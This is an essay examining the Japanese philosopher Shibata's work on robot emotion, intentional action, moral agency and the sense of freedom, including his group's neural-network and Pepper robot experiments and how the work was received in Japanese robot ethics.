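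That paper takes the details from the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda, who called emotions "urges" and regarded them as an inherited system for choosing actions. In the wild, most events have only local and short-lived effects, so when a lion appears, it is rational to forget everything distant and concentrate entirely on the lion. Fear makes a person do this automatically. It also selects a plan to suit the time available. A person with no time can only run in a panicky zigzag, but one with a little time can remember to turn left at the big pointed rock and jump into the river.

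Urges can also interrupt each other. A man running from a lion may eat fruit he is already holding. If he passes a tree full of fruit, hunger competes with fear, and he stops only if he can pick some and still get away. He feels how strong each urge is and follows the stronger one, without working out any probabilities. Toda thought the system worked badly in civilised life, where actions have distant consequences. For example, eating any food you find is acceptable in the wild but is theft in a town.

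Toda apparently did not connect his theory with the frame problem, but Shibata does, suggesting that emotion may be nature's answer to it. He quotes the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who had already written in 1987 that emotions fill gaps that pure reason leaves in our decisions, and that this is one of nature's ways of dealing with the problem.

His best evidence is a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. The man had damage to a part of the frontal lobes that links emotion with decision-making. One winter day he drove calmly over a patch of ice where another car had just spun, though most people would have braked in panic. Later, Damasio offered him two dates for his next appointment, and he spent half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When someone suggested the second date, he accepted it at once. Damasio proposes that bodily feelings normally mark some options as bad or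 good before we reason about them, which leaves only a few to consider. The patient's half hour is strikingly like R2D1's wait outside the door. But this is a single case, the brain damage may have affected more than the man's emotions, and he did better on the ice without fear.

Things other than emotion can also end a search. Shibata's paper cites the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, who argued that creatures with limited time and memory use "quick but dirty heuristics" in place of perfect logic. A program can stop after two seconds and act on the best answer it has found. Developers of language models let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers, which trades accuracy for speed, and no fear is involved. Even the interruptions in Toda's theory come from computing, where an "interrupt" suspends one task so that the machine can deal with another.

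A defender of Shibata could reply that a timer needs someone to set it. An animal with many needs has to decide for itself how much time each problem deserves, and whatever does this in a robot would function much like an emotion. That seems right, but it makes the claim partly a matter of definition. *On a decision making system with emotion*, an engineering paper that applies Toda's theory, describes its system with suitable caution as evolving to choose actions "as if it has an emotion".

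Fear also can't solve the whole problem, because the animal has to recognise that a situation is frightening before fear can narrow its attention. In a footnote, Shibata observes that frightening situations vary without limit, so an animal can't store them all or work each one out from scratch without the same explosion of data or computation. Toda's answer was that people recognise danger by a fast, practised skill. A trained network provides this kind of skill, so the network handles most of the problem of relevance, while emotion sets priorities and determines when to stop.

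### Moving an emotion into a robot

After the 2002 lecture, someone asked whether scientists who had explained emotion in the brain could then build it into a robot. Shibata thought they could transfer its function but not its mechanism. Human emotion relies on chemicals that circulate in the body, and the robots engineers were building had no place for them. But sadness has some function, and a robot might perform that function in a completely different way.

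Shibata supported this with the theory that emotion is a physiological solution to the problem of adapting to the environment, which the body provides without calculation. He attributed the theory only to "a certain cognitive scientist". This could plausibly be Toda, on whom Shibata later relied heavily. But the emphasis on the body sounds more like Damasio, and Shibata describes Toda's theory as an account of the mind's software that leaves out the hardware.

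Damasio's theory creates a difficulty for Shibata. If emotion is useful because the body settles matters without calculation, a robot that performs the same function on a computer chip is still calculating. He can answer that "without calculation" means without working through the options one by one, which a trained network can do. Damasio's theory also allows the brain to simulate the effects of a bodily reaction without producing the reaction, so the body's chemistry may not be needed every time. But performing a function of emotion is not enough to make the robot feel sad.

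Shibata's group then tried to build one such function in a project that ran from 2004 to 2006. According to the project's official summary in KAKEN, the main result was a group of neural networks, built in Tsukimoto's laboratory, that realised "an emotional function". Shibata says in his university profile that the networks simulated sympathy.

The method, described in slides from October 2006, combines training with a genetic algorithm, a procedure modelled on natural selection. Each network has its own starting weights, which serve as its genes. After training, the experimenters score every network and select the best. They then mix the selected networks' starting weights, add random mutations and give the results to the next generation. The example in the slides uses 60 networks and 100 generations. The offspring inherit the weights from before training, so they inherit a disposition to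 learn rather than what their parents learned. This fits Toda's idea that emotion has an inherited framework which experience fills in.

The group tested the function on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A player who calculates only their own gain in a single round will therefore betray. The project's report in KAKEN says that the function encouraged cooperation in a group "without calculation", and calls the result broadly positive.

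This is some evidence that a trained disposition can work where self-interested reasoning does badly. It has little to do with the frame problem, because a game with two moves is an even smaller world than chess. Cooperation is also weak evidence of sympathy, since a player in a repeated game can keep cooperation going by copying the other's last move, and nobody would call that rule sympathetic. Tsukimoto seems to have been aware of the danger of overinterpreting the simulation. Shibata recorded that when Tsukimoto demonstrated it at a workshop in 2007, he spoke very cautiously and dealt in advance with the obvious question of whether it was really emotion.

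The team also admitted in its KAKEN summary that it still did not know exactly how to study emotional functions and needed to think harder about their social side. Its next project, from 2007 to 2010, included a plan for a network based on an analysis of how the brain works, but the team conceded in a KAKEN progress report that this would be hard to achieve even by the final year. In the following project, from 2011 to 2014, Shibata and his colleagues took a robot that had reacted from memory and rebuilt it so that emotion would drive it.

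## Shibata's later work and the book's place in Japanese philosophy

Some philosophers in Japan thought that engineering could never produce an action done for a reason. Shibata used a story about toast to answer one of them, Shunsuke Kadowaki.

Kadowaki worked in phenomenology, the tradition of Husserl and Heidegger, which describes experience as people live through it. His book *Phenomenology of the Space of Reasons* is about intentionality, the directedness of thoughts, words and actions at something, and opposes the naturalism that Shibata defends. Shibata's review of it, *ロボットが＜現存在＞となるために* ("For a Robot to Become Dasein"), is undated but refers to a notice of June 2002, so he wrote it after his own book. Shibata admired Kadowaki's work but thought Kadowaki had only reached a starting point that naturalists could also accept, and had not yet taken the real step into anti-naturalism that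 he promised.

### The robot that makes toast

Shibata imagines that in ten or fifteen years the author, "K", has given up philosophy for robotics. K's first big job is to build a robot that intentionally makes toast for breakfast. When asked why it switched on the toaster, the robot has to be able to answer "to make toast".

K starts from the causal theory of action, on which an action is intentional if a suitable desire and belief cause it. He gives the robot a desire to make toast and the belief that it must switch on the toaster to do so. But the robot might get so excited about its first action that its arm trembles and hits the switch. The desire and belief would have caused the toast, though the robot didn't make it intentionally. So K tries to add an intention that controls the action from start to finish, but he doesn't know what to add. People brush their teeth intentionally every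 morning without noticing any intention to do it. He remembers his old view that an intention is not a separate mental state, and gives up on installing one.

K now has a dilemma. As an anti-naturalist, he holds that acting for a purpose can't be reduced to cause and effect, but as an engineer he has only causes to work with. If he succeeds, the robot's purposes will be nothing more than the product of those causes. He settles for a mechanism that makes ordinary toast on ordinary mornings, and wonders what could make its behaviour intentional. Dennett's answer is that it is intentional if we interpret it that way, and that there is no further fact. The philosopher George Wilson's answer is that only a conscious being truly guides its behaviour towards a goal, so K must make the robot conscious first. K is tempted by both answers but finds them dubious.

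Finally K remembers Heidegger, who held that only Dasein can act. Dasein is Heidegger's word for the kind of being we are, one that lives by projecting itself into possibilities. A basketball player does this when a sense of how the game might be won shapes every move. K drinks to this insight, forgets the robot, leaves the laboratory and is never heard of again.

Shibata argues that we have enough descriptions of Dasein and that somebody should now explain the mechanism. He admits that this is unreasonable to ask of Kadowaki, but he thinks that without such an explanation, these descriptions are a comfortable dead end for half-hearted naturalists and anti-naturalists alike.

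K's dilemma is weaker than it looks. A mint makes coins by ordinary causal processes, but physics doesn't explain why a coin is money, which depends on what people do with it. Similarly, a robot's movements could have an ordinary causal history and still count as making toast for a reason, because of how they fit with its other actions and its answers to questions. Kadowaki could therefore accept any blueprint K drew up and still deny that it explains what a reason is. But babies don't act for reasons, and it is fair to ask an anti-naturalist what changes in them as they become adults who do.

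### From an inner life to responsibility

We might blame an agent that acts for reasons, and by the end of his 2001 book Shibata had turned to the question of robот morality. According to Shimpei Okamoto's summary of the last chapter in the survey *日本におけるロボット倫理学* ("Robot Ethics in Japan", 2013), Shibata asked how one could get a robot to judge good and evil. He rejected the idea of a sensor for good and evil, since moral qualities don't seem to be physical things that a sensor could detect. He also rejected deriving the robot's moral judgements from those people already make about situations, because the robot would then have no motive to act on them, whereas a person who judges that something is wrong is normally moved to avoid it.

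Shibata himself proposed a "quale of good and evil", a second-order feeling that arises from a person's other feelings and judgements about a scene. Almost any combination of circumstances could produce this feeling, so a robot's morality would be subjective. He therefore wanted the robot's designers to also give it the illusion that its moral judgements reflect objective facts.

By 2010 Shibata was less hopeful. Okamoto reports that he imagined a "Neo-Crusoe" alone in deep space, who has no moral duties because nothing he does can affect anyone. Shibata compared this figure with autistic people, whom some writers had excluded from the moral community on the ground that they lack a grasp of other minds. He sided with Deborah Barnbaum, who argued against the exclusion. But he doubted that her argument would also admit a robot able to question and reject any rule, because such a robot, unlike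 autistic people, does not share birth, death, reproduction and much else with everyone around it.

In his July 2017 talk, Shibata argued that a robot can be a moral agent. People will not want to live with a passive mechanical doll, he reasoned, so a robot companion must act on its own desires and beliefs, as even a pet does in its limited way. We can't fully predict such a companion. Better physiology or physics might remove some of the uncertainty, but it would describe the companion's mind only from a third-person view, and its experience would remain closed to us. Shibata regards this closed inner world as the ultimate basis of autonomy. Nobody else can occupy the companion's point of view, so nobody can replace it, and it alone must answer for what it does. He concludes that once people recognise that a robot has a first-person view, it is already a moral agent.

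The argument does not show that responsibility follows from the privacy of experience. A newborn baby's pain is as private as anyone's, yet nobody blames the baby for anything. Courts hold companies liable although companies feel nothing. Shibata adds that responsibility comes from the rationality of an action, and that a perfectly rational agent would be 100 per cent responsible. Perhaps he means that the inner world determines whose action it is, and rationality determines how much blame the agent deserves. But rationality belongs to the third-person mind, and we can usually tell who did something without knowing about their qualia.

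His conclusion also depends on people recognising an inner life, which they can get wrong. Earlier in the same talk he had said that nobody can find out whether a robot has qualia. By October 2022, in *ロボットが道徳的行為者となるための３条件* ("Three Conditions for a Robot to Become a Moral Agent"), Shibata openly accepted this consequence. He held that a moral agent needs a body that lets us communicate with it, a first-person view and autonomy, and he called it fortunate that the last two depend on our regarding the candidate as having them. In the toast story, K had found much the same answer from Dennett dubious.

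Shibata can defend it because he is an anti-realist about morality. He thinks there are no moral facts for a theory to get right, and that people, robots and perhaps aliens are free to create a moral system together. This works well enough for responsibility, which a community can assign by its own rules, much as it decides what counts as money. It doesn't work for suffering, because no human agreement could make a robot hurt or stop it from hurting. Shibata also warns against taking a remote-controlled android for a moral agent because it looks human, but that can only be a mistake if there is a fact about whether the android is a moral agent.

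The difference matters for the principle on which he wants to found the new community. Shibata proposes starting with John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which permits any action that does not harm others, and giving every full member equal rights and duties. To apply the principle, members have to know who can be harmed. If they wrongly admit robots that feel nothing, they will restrict people for the sake of things that may have no welfare. Shibata also expects the robots to be mostly cleverer and stronger than we are, so we might stand to them as small children or people with dementia now stand to healthy adults. He places those groups around the full members, not among them, and other human beings could end up there too if rationality sets the standard.

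### Turning handles with Pepper

Researchers can test whether people recognise a robot as a moral agent. In a project that ran from 2011 to 2014, Shibata's group found that a robot's intentions felt more like those of a real other when it resisted people than when it cooperated. Shibata then led a project until 2019 on whether such encounters also change people's moral attitudes. Its thesis, as Shibata put it in *Philosophy of "mind and Society" through Making Robots with Personality*, was that for a robot to have individuality is for it to be a moral agent.

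Nagataki, Shibata and colleagues (2017), in *Robot As Moral Agent*, described the experiment on a poster for a cognitive science conference in London. The participants were 40 right-handed male students at a university in Japan. Each of them turned a handle while a partner turned another, and tried to keep the two in step without speaking. The design was between-subjects, meaning that each student took part in only one of four conditions:

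| Partner | Condition |
|---|---|
| Human | Face to face |
| Human | Back to back |
| Pepper, a humanoid robot made by SoftBank | "Rich": complex movements modelled on a person's, with turn-taking |
| Pepper | "Poor": a simple mechanism |

The researchers then measured how the students treated their partner in three ways. The students were told that the partner had diverted a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and they rated how responsible the partner was. In the dictator game, they divided a sum such as 1,000 yen between themselves and the partner as they liked. In the ultimatum game, the partner could refuse the division, in which case neither got anything. The group expected students to treat the rich robot rather like a human being, and to give the poor one almost no money and no blame.

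The poster contains hypotheses but no results, although the group had promised experimental support in its conference abstract. It also describes the poor robot inconsistently. The robot moves at random in the list of conditions, but follows the student's movements in the description of the task. Students might be cold towards a random robot because they can't keep in step with it, or towards a follower because it is always in step and never takes the lead.

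In *Can Robots be Moral Agents, Have Personality?*, Hashimoto, Konno, Nagataki and colleagues (2018) settled on a random robot and compared it with one that adapted to the student. They no longer told students to keep in step, so any synchrony would be spontaneous. They also added a round in which the partner offers the student 100 yen and keeps 900. A student who refuses gives up 100 yen to punish the partner, which suggests that they think it worth punishing. This is a clever measure because, unlike a rating, it costs the student money. The paper again ends with predictions.

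In *A robotic study on the origin and future of morality*, the annual report for 2019 on the group's next project, Nagataki states that even simple bodily synchrony led people to ascribe morality to a machine such as a robot. In a separate experiment, people found it quite hard to tell a machine from a human partner once the machine had learned to imitate human patterns of movement. Nagataki gives no figures for either experiment and doesn't say whether the data came from the 40 students of 2017.

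If they did, and if the groups were equal, each had ten students. At the usual threshold for significance, a comparison of two groups of ten has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Random assignment could still show that the robot's movements affected these students, but not that they would affect women, older people or anyone outside a Japanese university. The blame question is also a problem, because people may blame robots without having turned any handles with them. The 2018 paper cites a study by Takanori Komatsu in which, according to its title, Japanese students apply the same moral norms to humans and robots.

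Nagataki writes that the group's philosophical and experimental work together should let it defend the claim that robots can have the mind and body needed to live with people. The experiments seem to me poor support for the claim about minds, because they measure only what people ascribe to robots.

If a machine can gain moral standing by turning a handle in a lifelike way, such recognition is easy to gain and is weak evidence that the machine has a mind.

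### A robot that feels free

In December 2021 Shibata turned to how the robot would see itself, in a paper whose title begins *「自分は自由な行為者だ」という実感をもったロボットを制作するために* ("To Make a Robot with the Sense That 'I Am a Free Agent'"). In it he accepts epiphenomenalism, and so denies that mental events cause anything.

Shibata thinks physicalism leads directly to the conclusion that an intention, considered as something mental, causes nothing, because every physical event already has a sufficient physical cause. He compares mental life to the shadow of a moving car. People dislike this conclusion because it makes human actions look much like a cloud raining or a pebble breaking a window, and nobody blames the cloud or the pebble. A physicalist who thinks an intention is a brain state can avoid the conclusion, since the intention then causes whatever the brain state causes. Shibata declines to enter that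 debate and remarks that those who looked for a way out did not find one.

Emotion is Shibata's easiest case. Anger and grief seem to come over us and take control, so the claim that the body's chemistry determines them is not very surprising. He argues that reasoning differs only superficially. Brain processes follow the laws of chemistry rather than logic, but learning gives people dispositions that lead them to agree on, for example, how to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8.

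Shibata suggests that the sense of freedom is a mosaic of experiences rather than a single quale like pain. These experiences include doing what one wants, not being forced, being able to stop, and imagining having chosen differently. They are real, but together they produce the illusion of having escaped from causes altogether. A robot could have the experiences without the illusion, and engineers would not have to build a mechanism that breaks the laws of physics.

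The paper's argument only requires that feeling free does not depend on an uncaused will. Someone who believes that feelings are brain states with ordinary effects could therefore build such a robot, although the paper's subtitle raises the question of how anyone could do so if epiphenomenalism were not true.

Responsibility again depends on rationality, which comes in degrees. A person who is shoved from behind and knocks someone off a station platform bears no responsibility, and a small child bears less than an adult. Shibata concedes that this criterion is arbitrary from the standpoint of natural science, and that a society could choose to excuse nobody. He also answers the fatalist who starved because he believed his fate was already settled and did nothing. Shibata thinks you are right to say that you can do something other than whatever a prophet predicts, and that the prophet is also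 right to reply that this too was determined.

This is compatible with his earlier view that fear and other emotions help an animal to act in time. The physical process narrows the animal's attention and moves its legs, and the feeling of fear accompanies the process without contributing to it. So emotion is useful only if the word refers to the function, not the feeling. This is a problem for the 2001 book, in which the quale of good and evil was supposed to give the robot a motive. On the 2021 view, no quale can motivate anything. The underlying mechanism would have to motivate the robot, and a robot with that mechanism but no qualia would behave just as well.

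Shibata also writes that the new moral system needs a sense of freedom and that his next section will explain why, but that section bases responsibility on rationality. The system plausibly needs only a robot that can represent alternatives and respond to reasons, both of which are functional abilities.

William James made another objection, based on evolution, in 1890. If feelings had no effects, evolution could not have selected for them, and it would be a remarkable coincidence that injuries hurt and food is pleasant. Shibata could reply that laws tie each feeling to its brain state, but he would then have to accept as a brute fact that these laws match pain with injury and pleasure with food. Takayuki Suzuki's theory, which according to Usui ties experience to a creature's survival, has less trouble explaining this match.

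### The book's readers

*The Robot's Mind* seems to have received little published response. The only substantial discussion found in open sources is Okamoto's survey, which concentrates on the last chapter and the 2010 articles. Okamoto wrote partly to correct the impression given by Patrick Lin, an editor of the 2011 collection *Robot Ethics*, who had told the Japanese edition of the *Wall Street Journal* that he wanted a Japanese contribution and could not find one.

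Okamoto shows that Japanese philosophers had been writing about robots for decades. In 1971 Natsuhiko Yoshida worried that a robot with a mind would leave no room for anything transcendent in human beings. Ten years later Shozo Omori argued that asking whether a robot has a mind means asking whether we can treat it as having a soul, as we do with one another. Masao Kurosaki held that intelligence exists in a being's relations with others, not inside it. He also insisted that robot ethics applies to the people who make and use robots, just as we hold the owner responsible when a fierce dog bites someone.

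Okamoto presents Shibata's book and a 2004 collection to which Shibata contributed as part of a fuller treatment of the question that drew on analytic philosophy of mind. He singles out the book for also addressing ethics, and contrasts Shibata with Kurosaki because Shibata asked how the robot itself could be responsible. Kurosaki's warning still applies to the 2018 experiment, whose designers wanted people to hold the robot responsible instead of its manufacturer, an arrangement that might benefit the manufacturer.

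This is evidence that a specialist took the book seriously, but not that it changed the field. Usui's review of Suzuki, which discusses many of the same questions about qualia and physicalism, doesn't mention Shibata. The field's general framework has lasted better than any one contribution to it. In the 2026 edition of his introduction to the philosophy of mind, Takeshi Kanasugi writes that the basics have hardly changed in 18 years, though his new chapter questions the common assumption that the mind is located in the brain.

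Robot ethics has meanwhile moved towards the view that Omori and Kurosaki anticipated. In *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* ("Recent Debates on the Moral Status of Robots"), Jiro Inohara (2022) describes a "relational approach" as the turning point in the debate. Its best-known defenders, who include the American philosopher David Gunkel, avoid the unpromising search for facts about a robot's consciousness and study how people and robots interact. Naomi Nemura (2023), in *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* ("Where Is Robot Ethics Heading?"), likewise argues that interaction, rather than some underlying substance, makes something a moral agent or a moral patient (a being to whom we owe consideration).

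Shibata's 2022 position is close to the relational view, since he too lets our attitudes decide who counts as an agent. But he still holds that the inner world is a real phenomenon that depends on the physical facts. This makes his position less tidy than the relational view, but better in one respect. People have often treated animals and other people as if their suffering did not matter, and a critic who says this treatment was wrong needs to appeal to more than the relations that existed at the time.
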